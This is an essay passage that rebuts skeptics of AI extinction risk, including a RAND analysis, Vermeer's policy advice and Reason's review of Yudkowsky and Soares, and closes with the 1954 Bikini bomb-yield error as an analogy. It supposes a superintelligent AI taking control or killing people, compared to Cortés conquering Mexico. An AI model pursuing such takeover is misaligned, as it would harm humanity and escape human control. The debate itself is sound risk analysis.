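Someone who says only that the case for danger is unproven can point to the missing step without offering a rival theory. But the claim that "AI could never do this" needs its own defense, which is hard to give because it has to cover every route. RAND's team tried to defend such a claim about extinction and could not rule out two of the three routes they examined.

Vermeer's policy advice raises a similar problem. In Scientific American, he rejects a shutdown because people value the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". He prefers measures that would be useful even if AI were not dangerous, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and watching for new diseases. These measures are sensible and need little proof that AI is dangerous. But his team doubted that estimates of extinction risk are useful for policy. Anyone who says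 that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger is relying on at least a rough estimate of the danger, and ought to state it.

Reason's review complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments where they need evidence, and that they are suspiciously sure of themselves. Both criticisms have force, but the review does not establish its headline claim that superintelligent AI is not coming to kill the reader. It argues that language models only predict text, and that engineers write by hand the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans. But companies also use rewards to train the models themselves to complete tasks, so the division of labor this argument depends on was already breaking down. The review's other main argument is that markets and societies are too complex for any mind to steer. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could have perfect control, but Cortés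 conquered Mexico without being able to predict its economy.

Experts with a detailed theory can also be wrong about a danger they believe they have measured. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. They thought only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers knew far more about their bomb than anyone yet knows about a superintelligence, so anyone who puts the risk from one at almost zero should be able to explain why that estimate doesn't rest on a similar mistake.
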